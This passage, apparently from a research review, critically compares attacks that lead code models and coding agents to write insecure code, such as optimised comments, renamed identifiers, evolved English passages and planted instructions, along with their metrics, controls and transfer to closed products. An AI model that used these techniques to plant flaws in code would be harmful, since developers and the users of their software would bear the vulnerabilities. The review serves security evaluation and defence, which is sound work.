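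The recalculation also makes HACKODE and TPIA easier to compare, because their headline figures measure different things. HACKODE's 84.29% appears to be the share of problems for which the search found a comment that worked on three inputs at once. TPIA's 84.5% is closer to the chance that a finished comment works in one more program. The nearest equivalent for HACKODE is its success rate across all trials on new inputs, which is 58% for the working comments and about 49% when the problems without a working comment are included. The models, targets and scoring rules still differ, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that TPIA is the stronger attack.

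### Sampling, temperature and a control without the attack

Unless a study uses greedy decoding, the software draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures bring the draw closer to greedy decoding.

The table applies this to the earlier toy case, in which an edit raised the probability of `eval` from 0.40 to 0.60 and lowered that of `literal_eval` from 0.55 to 0.35. It treats the remaining 0.05 as a single harmless token.

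| How the study samples and counts | Insecure before the edit | Insecure after the edit | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| One sample at temperature 0.4 | 31% | 79% | 48 |
| One sample at temperature 1 | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| At least one insecure result in ten samples at temperature 1 | 99.4% | 99.99% | 0.6 |

Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the edit looks decisive even if it gives one token only a small lead. Under the "at least one in ten" rule, the attack looks almost perfect, but the model would nearly always have produced an insecure result without the edit.

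Jenko and colleagues sampled 100 completions per task at temperature 0.4. When they varied the temperature from 0 to 1, the insecure rate under attack fell as the temperature rose. GitHub Copilot didn't let them adjust the temperature, so results on Copilot apply to whatever setting GitHub used at the time.

More samples give a more precise rate for the tasks tested, but they don't show how the attack would do on other tasks. INSEC's final rate for each weakness comes from only four test tasks. With 400 completions, the rate for those four is fairly precise, but a fifth task could still give a very different result.

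Random sampling can also make an ineffective search look successful. If a model writes the target code in 10% of samples, 20 attempts with an unchanged prompt have an 88% chance of producing it at least once. A search that stops at the first insecure output could therefore be counted as a success even if none of its edits had any effect. HACKODE reduces this risk by testing a comment several times before accepting it. A study can remove the bias by calculating the ASR only from new samples drawn after the search ends.

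Those samples need a control, drawn in the same way from the prompt without the optimised text. In INSEC's results, CodeLlama-7B already had a high insecure rate for two of the 16 weaknesses, and the attack didn't raise it. If Jenko and colleagues had reported only the rate under attack, it would have looked like a success.

HACKODE has no control in which the models see the same reference code without the comment. The models couldn't solve the problems without a reference, but this doesn't show what they would write with an unmodified one. They might copy it correctly almost every time, and then nearly all of the 84.29% would be due to the comment. But they might also introduce off-by-one errors when adapting it, and the published figures don't distinguish those errors from the ones the attack caused.

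Studies also need a consistent rule for counting responses that contain no code. Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b sometimes answered HACKODE's questions in plain text, which lowered their ASR. HACKODE attributes the code models' higher rates to this, so the difference may have little to do with how readily each model copies a flaw. Tessa and colleagues keep refusals and empty responses in the denominator. Leaving them out would raise the success rate of any attack that often makes the model return nothing.

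### Does the insecure code still work?

A developer will probably discard a completion that crashes, whether or not it is secure, so a third-party attacker succeeds only if the code both does the task and contains the flaw. Suppose 60 of 100 completions contain the target code, but only 25 of those 60 pass the functional tests. TPIA's criterion would give an ASR of 60%, although the developer would probably keep at most 25 of those 60 after a quick trial.

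Benchmarks that test both function and security can measure how often code works but is insecure. However, they usually report the share of code that is both working and secure, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues described at the start. An attack can lower that share by making code insecure or by breaking it. If the share falls from 50% to 20%, the entire 30-point drop might come from broken code. An attack study therefore needs to report the working-but-insecure share separately.

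INSEC measures function differently. The attack adds its comment to every request, so a comment that ruined ordinary completions would soon make the developer suspicious. Jenko and colleagues took programming problems with known solutions, removed one line from each solution and asked the model to restore it. They then divided the unit-test pass rate under attack by the pass rate without the attack. If the pass rate fell from 40% to 36%, for example, the ratio would be 90%.

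The ratio depends on how many tries the model gets. On C++ and JavaScript tasks with human-written solutions, StarCoder-3B kept 78.0% of its original pass rate when each completion counted separately, and 99.8% when one correct completion in ten was enough. The single-completion figure is closer to what a developer would notice, since an editor normally shows one suggestion at a time.

Jenko and colleagues tested whether the model's code worked on ordinary programming problems and whether it was secure on a separate set of tasks. Even a ratio of 100% would therefore not show how many of the insecure completions could pass functional tests. Their result does support the claim that the attack is hard to notice in everyday use.

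### What a comparable figure needs

A reader can compare success rates from two studies only if both provide at least the following information.

1. **The scoring rule and its error rate.** All four attack studies state their rule. INSEC's comes with a manual check of false positives, though not of false negatives.
2. **Counts of prompts attempted, excluded and successfully attacked.** Li and colleagues give the number attacked for each model, which makes it possible to recalculate AdvPro's rates. HACKODE's main experiment has a clear total of 35 problems, but its assistant test reports percentages without their denominators.
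3. **The insecure rate without the optimised text, under the same conditions.** AdvPro, TPIA and INSEC have this control, and HACKODE doesn't.
4. **The sampling settings, and results on inputs that the search did not use.** INSEC reports its temperature, its number of samples and results on separate test tasks. HACKODE reports results on new inputs but leaves most generation settings at each model's defaults. AdvPro's settings are clear, but its ASR comes from the same prompts that it edits.
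5. **The share of completions that are both working and insecure.** AdvPro and HACKODE don't measure whether the generated code works. According to Jenko and colleagues, TPIA doesn't test function either, while DeceptPrompt, a 2023 attack that changes the natural-language request, does ensure that the code still works. INSEC tests function only on its separate set of ordinary tasks.

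## Does a prompt found on one model work on another?

The most widely used coding assistants run on models whose weights are private, so an attacker has to run a gradient search on an open model and hope the resulting text also works on the private one. Even an assistant built on an open model will rarely receive the exact prompt used in the search, and it may run a compressed copy of the model.

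Tests of transfer measure different things. Some keep the same model and change only the wording around the optimised text. Others replace the model with a compressed copy of it, another open model, or a closed product whose model and prompt are unknown.

### New wording around the same comment

HACKODE's attacker controls only the page that the assistant looks up, and doesn't know the developer's question, the assistant's instructions or the prompt template. But *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* assumes that the attacker knows the model, arguing that many software companies run open models on their own machines to avoid leaking private code.

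As reported earlier, 37.85% of the working comments succeeded on all five new prompts in the test, and 83.58% succeeded on at least one. The average success rate was 58% per trial. If every comment had the same 58% chance on every prompt, only about 7% would have worked on all five and about 1% on none. The actual shares were 38% and 16%, so some comments hardly depend on the surrounding wording, while others work only on the prompts used in the search. An attacker could find the reliable ones by testing each comment on a few new prompts before publishing it.

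Much of this reliability seems to come from optimising on three varied inputs. Comments optimised on one fixed input succeeded in 32.48% of trials, compared with 57.97% for the full method. Both methods' rates are consistent with tests on 27, 28, 33 and 30 problems for the four models, the same numbers that the full search solved. Testing only on problems the full search solved would favour the full method somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the 25-point gap.

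Overfitting may explain why a comment that works on one prompt fails on another. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, took GCG suffixes optimised to jailbreak Mistral-7B on one request and tried them on others. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5, which the paper describes as failed optimisations, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, more often than those with a lower loss. The most widely effective suffix worked in 93.1% of cases, although its loss was 2.04. Pushing the loss lower on one prompt may mean exploiting details that other prompts don't share. However, Mistral-7B is weakly guarded and might have answered some of these requests without any suffix.

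The ChatChat test described earlier kept the weights of Mistral-7b and CodeLlama-7b but changed the application around them. Most of the working comments still worked (82.14% for Mistral-7b and 69.70% for CodeLlama-7b). The researchers put the planted solutions on local web pages and had the assistant search those, so that nothing harmful reached the internet. The rates therefore don't measure how often an attacker could get the assistant to pick the planted page over all the others, which a real attack would depend on.

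### A compressed copy of the same model

Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. With four bits, each weight is stored as one of only 16 values. Rounding changes the weights slightly, and so changes the model's probabilities. If a comment has raised an insecure token's probability to 0.51 and left the safe token's at 0.49, a small change can make the safe token the more likely one.

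*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* tested its comments on 4-bit copies of the models made with two standard tools, GPTQ and BitsAndBytes. On average, 48.07% of the comments still worked on the GPTQ copies and 53.45% on the BitsAndBytes copies. The lowest rate was 29.63%, for Llama2-7b with GPTQ. That copy sometimes produced irrelevant text even when it had the reference solution, so some of the failures were due to damage to the model rather than better resistance to the attack.

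The paper's description of the test doesn't specify which prompts were used, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from compression. If they were the prompts on which the comments had already worked, rounding the weights disabled about half the comments. If they were new prompts, the success rate on the full-size models would have been only about 58% anyway, and compression lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

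### From one open model to another

AdvPro provides the broadest test of transfer between open models. Li and colleagues took the prompts that had succeeded on each of their 13 models and ran them on the other 12. Transfer rates ranged from 8% to 62% and averaged 31%.

Prompts transferred only slightly better within the CodeGen, CodeGen2 and PolyCoder families (36% on average) than between all other pairs of models (30%). The choice of source and target model made a bigger difference, as these averages over the other 12 open models show.

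| Model | Its prompts on other models | Other models' prompts on it |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2-16B | 43% | 29% |
| StarCoder | 33% | 21% |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 17% | 44% |

Li and colleagues suggest that prompts found on more robust models transfer better. One possible reason is that AdvPro stops editing at the first success, so prompts found on an easily attacked model may be edited too lightly to work on a more robust one. But PolyCoder-0.4B doesn't fit this pattern. It was the easiest model to attack, yet prompts found on it worked better on other models than those found on the larger PolyCoder model.

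Individual cells in the matrix are based on very few prompts. AdvPro succeeded on about 27 prompts for PolyCoder-2.7B, so if each is counted at most once, a transfer rate of 8% from that model means only one or two successes.

Li and colleagues also tried the prompts on text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series. The rates ranged from 9% to 25% across source models (the text also gives the maximum as 26%) and averaged 16%. They don't report how often text-davinci-003 wrote the vulnerable line on the original prompts, but the open models did so on 15.7% of all the original prompts. If the test included prompts that text-davinci-003 already completed insecurely, much of the 16% could be unrelated to the attack. The percentages in the matrix suggest that the number of prompts varied with the target, which would make sense if they excluded such prompts, but they don't say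 that they did.

### Do similar importance rankings make an attack transfer?

Li and colleagues found that the variable names that matter most in a prompt are largely the same across models. They ranked the names by attribution score for each model, then measured the distance between two rankings by adding up the squared differences in each name's position. For example, if two models' rankings of four names are identical except that the first two are swapped, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The average distances between models ranged from 2.46 to 10.31, while two random rankings of 18 names, the average number in a prompt, would have an expected distance of 969.

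The paper concludes that an open model could guide attacks on a closed one. The models do agree, but part of that agreement may arise because AdvPro adds up token scores, which favours long names in every model.

Similar rankings also don't guarantee that prompts will transfer. The distance between the rankings of CodeGen-2B and PolyCoder-2.7B is 6.47, and it is the same in both directions by definition. But prompts from CodeGen-2B worked on PolyCoder-2.7B 62% of the time, while those from PolyCoder-2.7B worked on CodeGen-2B only 8% of the time. The ranking depends only on the size of each gradient, so a name can rank high for both models even if replacing it with the same new name affects them in opposite ways.

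Knowing the ranking also wouldn't help an attacker much. AdvPro did only about four percentage points worse on the model under attack when it chose where to edit at random, so a perfect copy of a closed model's ranking would probably improve the attack by no more than that. The attacker would still need to run the edited prompts on the closed model to see which ones worked.

### CodeGeeX and GitHub Copilot

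TPIA reports by far the highest rates on closed products. Yang and colleagues optimised comments on the open model CodeGeeX2-6b, then tried them by hand in two commercial assistants in VS Code, CodeGeeX and GitHub Copilot. CodeGeeX runs an undisclosed version of the same model family, while Copilot runs a model they had no access to. The table compares the results with those on CodeGeeX2-6b for the same collection of programming problems.

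| Language | CodeGeeX2-6b | CodeGeeX | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 79.6% | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| Python | 95.0% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Java | 80.8% | 71.7% | 74.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 90% on both products "in all threat cases", but only the Python averages are that high. The test used 620 items, which would be 20 for each of the 31 threat cases. If each product received all 620, five of the six rates for the products are consistent with that split, and the overall rates are about 82% for CodeGeeX and 76% for Copilot.

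Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the products wrote the target code without the comment. On the same problems, CodeGeeX2-6b wrote it without the comment in 0.1% of cases for C and C++ and about 13% for Python and Java. If the products' rates were close to these, the comment would still account for most of the effect.

The paper gives no version for either product and no test dates, so it is harder to know which systems the results describe. It describes Copilot as running on Codex, OpenAI's code model from 2021 (OpenAI now uses the name for a coding agent). Its references to the CodeGeeX and VS Code websites date from May 2024, so the tests may have been run around then. GitHub can change the model behind Copilot without users installing anything, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the same system.

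These comments probably transferred so much better than AdvPro's prompts because they contain readable hints, such as keywords taken from the target code. In the published Copilot example, the comment was in a function in one file, and Copilot wrote the destructive command after a call to that function in another file. Any model that has learned to pick up names from its context could follow such a hint. AdvPro's random names contain no comparable hint, so their effect depends more on how a particular model reacts to them. Testing TPIA's comments on Copilot without the keywords would help check this explanation, but Yang and colleagues removed the keywords only in tests on open models.

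The problems were also short, self-contained exercises, which gave the comment little other code to compete with.

### Transfer between chat models

Early work on jailbreaks also reported strong transfer. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and that some worked on models with different vocabularies and training. One of their measures counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. That measure fits an attacker who can keep trying, but an attacker who plants a comment in a published file has to choose one text in advance.

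*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested optimised token sequences, called triggers, on 13 open chat models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Vulnerability depended heavily on the type of safety training. Models trained on preferences between pairs of answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the triggers were optimised directly on them. Models trained only on examples of good answers were highly susceptible, although they refused many unsafe requests without a trigger.

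The most recent evidence on closed models is from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), who found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that text optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. They planted the text in emails and documents that an agent reads while doing a task for its user. It stated the attacker's goal in plain words, such as sending an email to a stranger, and GCG optimised the tokens before and after the goal. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases on the open model Qwen3-4B, and the attacks generalised well to new tasks on the same model.

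These results weaken the idea that a readable hint is enough for transfer, since the attacker's goal was as readable to GPT-5 as to Qwen3-4B. But that goal was an instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for, which a well-trained agent should ignore. A fragment of insecure code in a comment isn't an instruction, and the code around a task is useful context for an agent. Hints about how to write a line of code may therefore transfer better than planted instructions.

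### Coding agents of 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published test of whether gradient-optimised text makes a closed model or coding agent from 2025 or 2026 write insecure code. The rates for CodeGeeX and Copilot don't fill this gap because both are completion tools from an earlier generation. HACKODE's rates don't fill it either, because its largest model had 15 billion parameters and the paper leaves closed models to future work.

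Tan and colleagues give one reason to expect lower rates. They ran GCG with full access to three open models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. On requests for harmful code, such as a script to delete audit logs, the success rate was 66.1% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 63.4% for one with 1 billion, and 12.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. If a search rarely succeeds even with the target's own gradients, a prompt found on another model will probably do worse. But the three models come from different developers, so size may not be the cause, and the attacks were jailbreaks, which have to overcome the model's training to refuse.

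Attacks that don't use gradients show that current agents can still be steered by details of the code they read. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to rename the identifiers in Python files so that they suggested an insecure choice, for example by implying that a command came from a trusted source. It tested each agent only on files for which that agent had never produced the targeted weakness in ten attempts. When all six agents ran the open model Qwen-3.5-27B, the renamed files led to the weakness in 22.5% to 56.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% to 20.0% for random renaming. This suggests that most of the effect came from the meaning of the names.

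Chang and colleagues also report that the renamed files transferred across models. The attacker needed no knowledge of the victim's model, agent or prompt language. This fits the explanation for TPIA's results, because a misleading name can have the same meaning across models.

Sun and colleagues found a similar dependence on meaning in agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models. Nearby insecure code had little effect when its type of flaw couldn't occur in the new code. When asked to explain a vulnerable implementation, the agents attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may not reflect the actual cause, but they are consistent with the experiment.

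An attack's success also depends on the software around the model. Chang and colleagues tested six agents that all used the same Qwen model, and the highest success rate was two and a half times the lowest. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which studied planted content in code repositories, also found large differences between agents. Codex running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was the most susceptible, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant. Success rates also varied with the user's request and were highest when the user asked the agent to run a project's tests. A transfer test on a current product would therefore need to report the agent software and the type of task as well as the model.

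## How much does the gradient add over searches that do without it?

AdvPro provides the most direct test, because Li and colleagues ran it both with and without attribution scores. The average attack success rate over 13 models was 39.3% when the scores determined where to edit and 35.1% when the locations were random. Attribution added 4.2 percentage points (12% in relative terms), or about four more successful prompts per model. Removing the renaming rule lowered the success rate by almost four times as much.

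The gain is probably real. The 13 models were tested on about 1,240 prompts in total, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large in that many independent attempts. But the same prompts were reused across models, so the attempts weren't fully independent, and the true gain could be noticeably smaller or larger.

Li and colleagues explain the small gain by the short prompts, in which a random choice often hits an important place anyway. The prompts contain 18 variable names on average. If AdvPro renamed one at random in each of its 20 rounds, each name would have a 68% chance of changing at least once. In a file with 180 names, the chance would be 11%. Attribution may therefore help more in long files, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

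Attribution might also make the search faster without letting it succeed on more prompts, given enough rounds. The paper's abstract does credit it with a speedup. Suppose that on a prompt where the attack can eventually succeed, each round succeeds 10% of the time with attribution and 7% of the time without it. After five rounds, the success rates would be 41% and 30%. After 20 rounds they would be 88% and 77%, and after 100 rounds both would be close to 100%. With a cap of 20 rounds, the faster search would therefore have a higher success rate even if it couldn't succeed on any more prompts. Attribution also needs a backward pass that random choice doesn't, so a comparison at equal rounds slightly overstates its advantage.

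The test covers only the choice of location, so the result doesn't apply to token-gradient searches, which use the gradient to pick the words.

### INSEC: random changes to a short comment

INSEC, the attack by Jenko and colleagues, searches for the same kind of text as TPIA but uses only the model's outputs. Its comment is usually five tokens long, and a malicious editor extension would insert it above the line the model is completing. The search uses another code model's tokenizer, so it doesn't need the attacked model's. In a test on StarCoder-3B, this gave about the same rate of insecure code as using the model's own tokenizer.

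For each type of weakness, the program builds a pool of 20 comments and then repeats three steps.

1. Copy every comment and replace a random number of its tokens, at random positions, with random tokens from the vocabulary.
2. Sample 16 completions for each of four training tasks with each comment, and count how many are insecure.
3. Keep the best 20 comments, old or new.

Four further tasks decide which comment wins.

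Counting insecure completions gives the search a much noisier signal than computing a loss does. One forward pass can detect a rise in the target's probability from 0.40 to 0.45. An insecure rate based on 64 completions has a standard error of up to six percentage points, so the search will often rank a comment with a true rate of 50% above one with a true rate of 55%.

Even so, the search worked on every system Jenko and colleagues tried: StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B, three StarCoder2 models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot as of June 2024. The share of insecure completions rose by around 50 percentage points, for example from 22% to 73% on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The pass rate on ordinary programming problems fell by less than 22% in relative terms on every system, and hardly at all on the two commercial ones.

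The most expensive search on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost $5.80 for one type of weakness. It used 1.3 million output tokens, which would be 65,000 to 130,000 completions at 10 to 20 tokens each. A search on the open models took about six hours on a rented graphics card and cost an estimated $6 to $12.

### How good were INSEC's comments before optimisation?

Much of INSEC's success comes from its starting comments, which it generates in five ways:

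- random tokens
- a to-do note implying that the code below has a flaw
- an instruction to use the tokens that make the code insecure, or to avoid those that make it secure
- a false sign that the program has already cleaned the user's input
- a comment that the model itself writes when asked what would precede a piece of insecure code.

On StarCoder-3B, the starting comments alone brought the rate of insecure code to 50%. The paper reports 80% for fully optimised comments on the same model, though possibly on different tasks. Optimisation that started only from random tokens did worse than the full method. For most types of weakness, the most effective comment was derived from an instruction about secure or insecure tokens.

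The search's contribution varied across three of the paper's cases. In one, a starting comment that named a weak key size made CodeLlama-7B write the insecure key every time, so the search had nothing to improve. In another, a comment naming an unsafe file function succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The search kept the function's name, replaced the other tokens with unusual symbols and raised the rate to 96%. In the third, which involved a buffer of the wrong size, no starting comment exceeded 14% on StarCoder-3B. The search reached 63%, starting from random tokens that weren't the best in the initial pool.

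HACKODE has no comparable test of its starting text, which gives the model a similar hint.

INSEC can also optimise comments directly on a closed model, which a gradient search can't. When Jenko and colleagues transferred comments from StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the insecure rates were 55% and 59%, compared with 73% for comments optimised on it directly. A gradient search would have to transfer its comments in the same way, so to match INSEC it would need to find comments good enough to close that gap of 14 to 18 points.

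### DeceptPrompt: evolving a paragraph of ordinary English

*DeceptPrompt* (Wu, Liu and Xiao, 2023), an earlier attack, used evolutionary search to produce text that reads naturally. It put about ten sentences of harmless background, such as a description of the C language, before a programming request. ChatGPT paraphrased this passage to create 100 versions. Over 150 iterations, the search favoured the best versions, swapped sentences between them, replaced words with synonyms and occasionally had ChatGPT rewrite a version.

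The search needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights or gradients. It scores each version of the passage by how probable it makes the target code, which the researchers made by inserting a flaw by hand into the model's own secure answer. The score weights the flawed part separately, so that the ordinary code doesn't outweigh the few tokens that contain the flaw. An attacker couldn't compute this score for a service that returns only text.

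The test set had 40 cases. The first column of results counts cases in which the model wrote the target flaw without any added passage.

| Model | No passage | Optimised passage |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0 | 25 |
| StarChat-15B | 4 | 16 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 4 | 18 |
| WizardCoder-3B | 9 | 20 |

The abstract gives the average improvement as 50%, but the average rise is 39 percentage points. The 50% figure is close to the average success rate under attack. CodeLlama's baseline is zero because the researchers selected cases where it had produced secure code.

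The unoptimised passage wasn't tested, so some of the rise may come from putting ten sentences in front of the request. But the search did contribute something, since successes on CodeLlama fell from 25 to 17 when it used groups of 40 versions instead of 100. Without a gradient to show which changes are promising, the program seems to depend on trying many.

### XOXO: renaming with and without guidance

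*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a guided search with an unguided one, but the guidance came from the model's confidence instead of a gradient. The attacker is a malicious colleague who renames variables and functions in shared code. When a coding assistant later includes that code in a prompt, the new names push the model towards insecure code. In one demonstration, shortening one setting's name made GitHub Copilot write a database query open to SQL injection. GitHub fixed that case after the researchers reported it.

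The unguided search tries one rename at a time until the output goes wrong. The guided search, Greedy Cayley Graph Search (unrelated to GCG), records how each rename affects the model's confidence, measured as the average log probability of the tokens it writes. It then combines renames in order, starting with the one that left confidence lowest.

This relies on a finding by Štorek and colleagues that, in open models, two renames that each lower confidence usually lower it further when applied together. For example, if confidence starts at −0.10 and two renames separately reduce it to −0.15 and −0.20, applying both might give −0.28.

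The abstract's 73.20% success rate is an average over three benchmarks. Two of them count any code that fails a test as a success, and the average on those two was 83.67%. On CWEval, where the code had to pass every functional test and fail a security test, the average was 52.26%. These are the CWEval results for five open models.

| Model | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 60.3% | 62.6% |
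| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 48.3% | 55.0% |

Gradient guidance added 2.7 percentage points on average, which is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The number of tasks was also small. Without an attack, the models succeeded on 36% to 52% of tasks, which would be 9 to 13 tasks if the benchmark has 25. Each of those would then be worth 8 to 11 points.

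On HumanEval+, one of the benchmarks where any error counts, guidance added about five points. It may help more there because a loss of confidence shows only that the model is moving away from its original answer, and the new answer could be either insecure or just broken. A score based on specific target code, like those of AdvPro and DeceptPrompt, might guide the search better.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance either, because only the guided search combines renames. A fairer control would combine them at random. Still, trying single renames without guidance can be effective. This unguided search succeeded 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, whose service didn't reveal token probabilities. The guided search succeeded 50% of the time on GPT-4.1.

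### Instructions written by hand

An attacker can also skip the search and ask for the flaw directly. *MaPPing Your Model* (Heibel and Lowd, 2024) tested this on seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, by adding a plain instruction of under 500 bytes to their prompts. Each instruction described a specific insecure choice in a way that made it sound innocent. In 16 scenarios covering eight CWEs, every model wrote the intended vulnerability at least 75% of the time, and GPT-4o did so every time. Without the instruction, the models produced only a few vulnerabilities.

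This test used one sample per scenario and didn't check whether the code worked. Heibel and Lowd did check this in a separate experiment, using three general flaws that fit almost any program, such as resetting the random number generator to a fixed value. Five of the seven models included each flaw more than 95% of the time, and the stronger models still solved nearly as many programming problems as before.

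*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) reports that direct instructions worked better than its other techniques, with an average success rate of 55%. In *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, Zhao and Geng (2025) used a language model to write the malicious comments and reported that GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct produced more insecure code. Their success rate of 277.7% can't be a share of attempts, so it isn't comparable with the other figures.

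Handwritten comments did far worse in the tests of TPIA than in Heibel and Lowd's, probably because the TPIA tests used models designed to continue code, while Heibel and Lowd used chat models trained to follow instructions.

On a chat model, an optimised comment may have little room to improve on a plain request. Optimisation could still help by avoiding an instruction that a reviewer would recognise or a well-trained agent would refuse. To measure that advantage, a study would have to compare both how often each kind of text works and how often people and agents spot it.

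### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

The attacks differ not only in their scoring rules but also in the access they need, what they change and how much they search. In the table, TPIA, by Yang and colleagues, represents the token-gradient searches.

| Attack | Access needed | What changes | Size of the search | Readability | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPro | Weights and gradients | Names and statements in the prompt | Up to 20 rounds | Valid code with random names | Exact vulnerable line |
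| TPIA | Weights and gradients | A 12-token comment | 4,000 candidates per full pass | Code fragments among odd tokens | Target code at the intended position |
| INSEC | Outputs only | A comment, usually 5 tokens | Perhaps 65,000 to 130,000 completions | Mostly meaningless to people | CodeQL finds the targeted weakness |
| DeceptPrompt | Token probabilities | About ten sentences before the request | Up to about 15,000 scored passages | Ordinary English | Working code with the target flaw |
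| XOXO | Outputs, plus token probabilities if guided | Names in surrounding code | About 2,900 to 5,900 queries on CWEval | Valid code with some new names | Passes functional tests, fails a security test |
| Handwritten instruction | Ability to insert text | Under 500 bytes of text | None | Plain English | CodeQL or a person finds the targeted weakness |

The attacks' success rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. A handwritten instruction succeeded every time on GPT-4o, but in only 16 trials, and the generated code didn't have to work. TPIA succeeded 84.5% of the time in a test that required specific code in about 1,500 programs.

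The same success rate can mean different things for different attacks, because AdvPro and XOXO tailor their edits to each prompt, whereas INSEC has to find one comment that works on tasks not used in its search. If XOXO finds successful renames for five out of ten tasks, with a different set for each, its rate is 50%. If one INSEC comment makes half the completions insecure on new tasks, its rate is also 50%, but the attacker can reuse that comment without searching again.

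The search sizes aren't directly comparable. The model has to generate a whole piece of text for a completion, but it can score a candidate against known target code in one forward pass. Also, some totals cover a single prompt, while others cover a comment meant for many programs.

### The missing experiment

To measure what the gradient adds, researchers would need to run at least three searches on the same open model:

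- a search that shortlists tokens by gradient and tests them by their loss on the target code
- a search that draws tokens at random and tests them by the same loss
- a search that draws tokens at random and counts insecure completions, as INSEC does.

Measuring the gradient's contribution would require comparing three searches: one that shortlists candidates using gradients, one that shortlists them at random but sees the model's probabilities, and one that searches at random without seeing them. All three would need the same computation, target code, comment length and starting text, and the same scorer would have to test the final comments on new programs. The difference between the first two searches would measure the effect of the gradient, and the difference between the two random searches would measure the effect of seeing the probabilities. Comparing TPIA with INSEC mixes these effects,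 because TPIA uses both gradients and probabilities and INSEC uses neither.

The researchers should also repeat the experiment from two starting points, random tokens and text that already names the insecure code, because INSEC's results suggest that the starting point could matter as much as the search method.

GCG and a random search would be easy to compare at equal computation. With its default settings, GCG tests 512 candidates per step. Computing the gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which together require roughly as much computation as testing three more candidates. A random search with the same computation could therefore test only about three extra candidates per step.

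The gradient would probably matter most once helpful replacement tokens become rare. Suppose each search tests 512 candidates per step, and the gradient makes helpful tokens five times as common among them. Early on, when one token in 500 helps, a random search would find about one helpful token per step and the gradient search about five, so both could make progress. Later, when only one in 5,000 helps, the random search would need about ten steps to find one and the gradient search about two. Both might succeed on an easy target before this difference had much effect, but on a hard target a fixed budget could run out before the random search made much progress.

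A brief search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that made this comparison for insecure code. The simplest version would need only a small change to TPIA's program, so that it picks 400 tokens at random instead of shortlisting 400 by gradient.

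## How do these attacks differ from gradient-based jailbreaks?

HACKODE and TPIA take most of their search method from GCG, which Zou and colleagues built to jailbreak chat models. All three replace tokens to make a chosen target text more probable. In a jailbreak, the target is the start of an answer to a request that the model was trained to refuse. In an insecure-code attack, the target is the flawed code itself, and the model would fulfil the request even without the attack.

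### An agreeing opening or a line of code

Zou and colleagues considered using the harmful answer itself as the target, but many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and a target written for one request would not help find a suffix that works on many. GCG instead raises the probability that the model opens its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it, because a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. A target of just "Sure" would be too short, since the optimised suffix could produce it by changing the subject.

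A search can produce the target opening without the harmful answer it stands in for. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an extreme case. For each of three open models, the researchers optimised one suffix over 25 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B then gave agreeable answers about unrelated subjects, such as fitness tips and Marvel characters. Their answers averaged 0.049 and 0.026 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch was smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Li, Guo and colleagues found that GCG produced the exact opening in 54% of cases, but an automatic evaluator judged only 38% of the attacks successful.

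In an insecure-code attack, the target text is much closer to the attacker's goal than in a gradient-based jailbreak. If the model writes the target code in the right place, the program contains the flaw, although the program may not work or an outsider may not be able to reach the flaw.

| | GCG jailbreak | Insecure-code attack |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Forbidden | An ordinary programming task |
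| Target text | An opening that agrees to the request | A flawed line or snippet |
| Main obstacle | Training to refuse | Other code is more probable at that point |
| Source of the optimised text | The user | A tester, a third party or a compromised tool |
| Victims | Mostly people outside the conversation | The developer and the software's users |
| Who must not notice | Nobody in the conversation | The developer and any reviewer |
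| What the output must also do | Contain usable harmful content | Complete the developer's task |
| Usual checks | Refusal phrases, or judgement by a person or model | Comparison with the target, static analysis, tests |

### The user as attacker or victim

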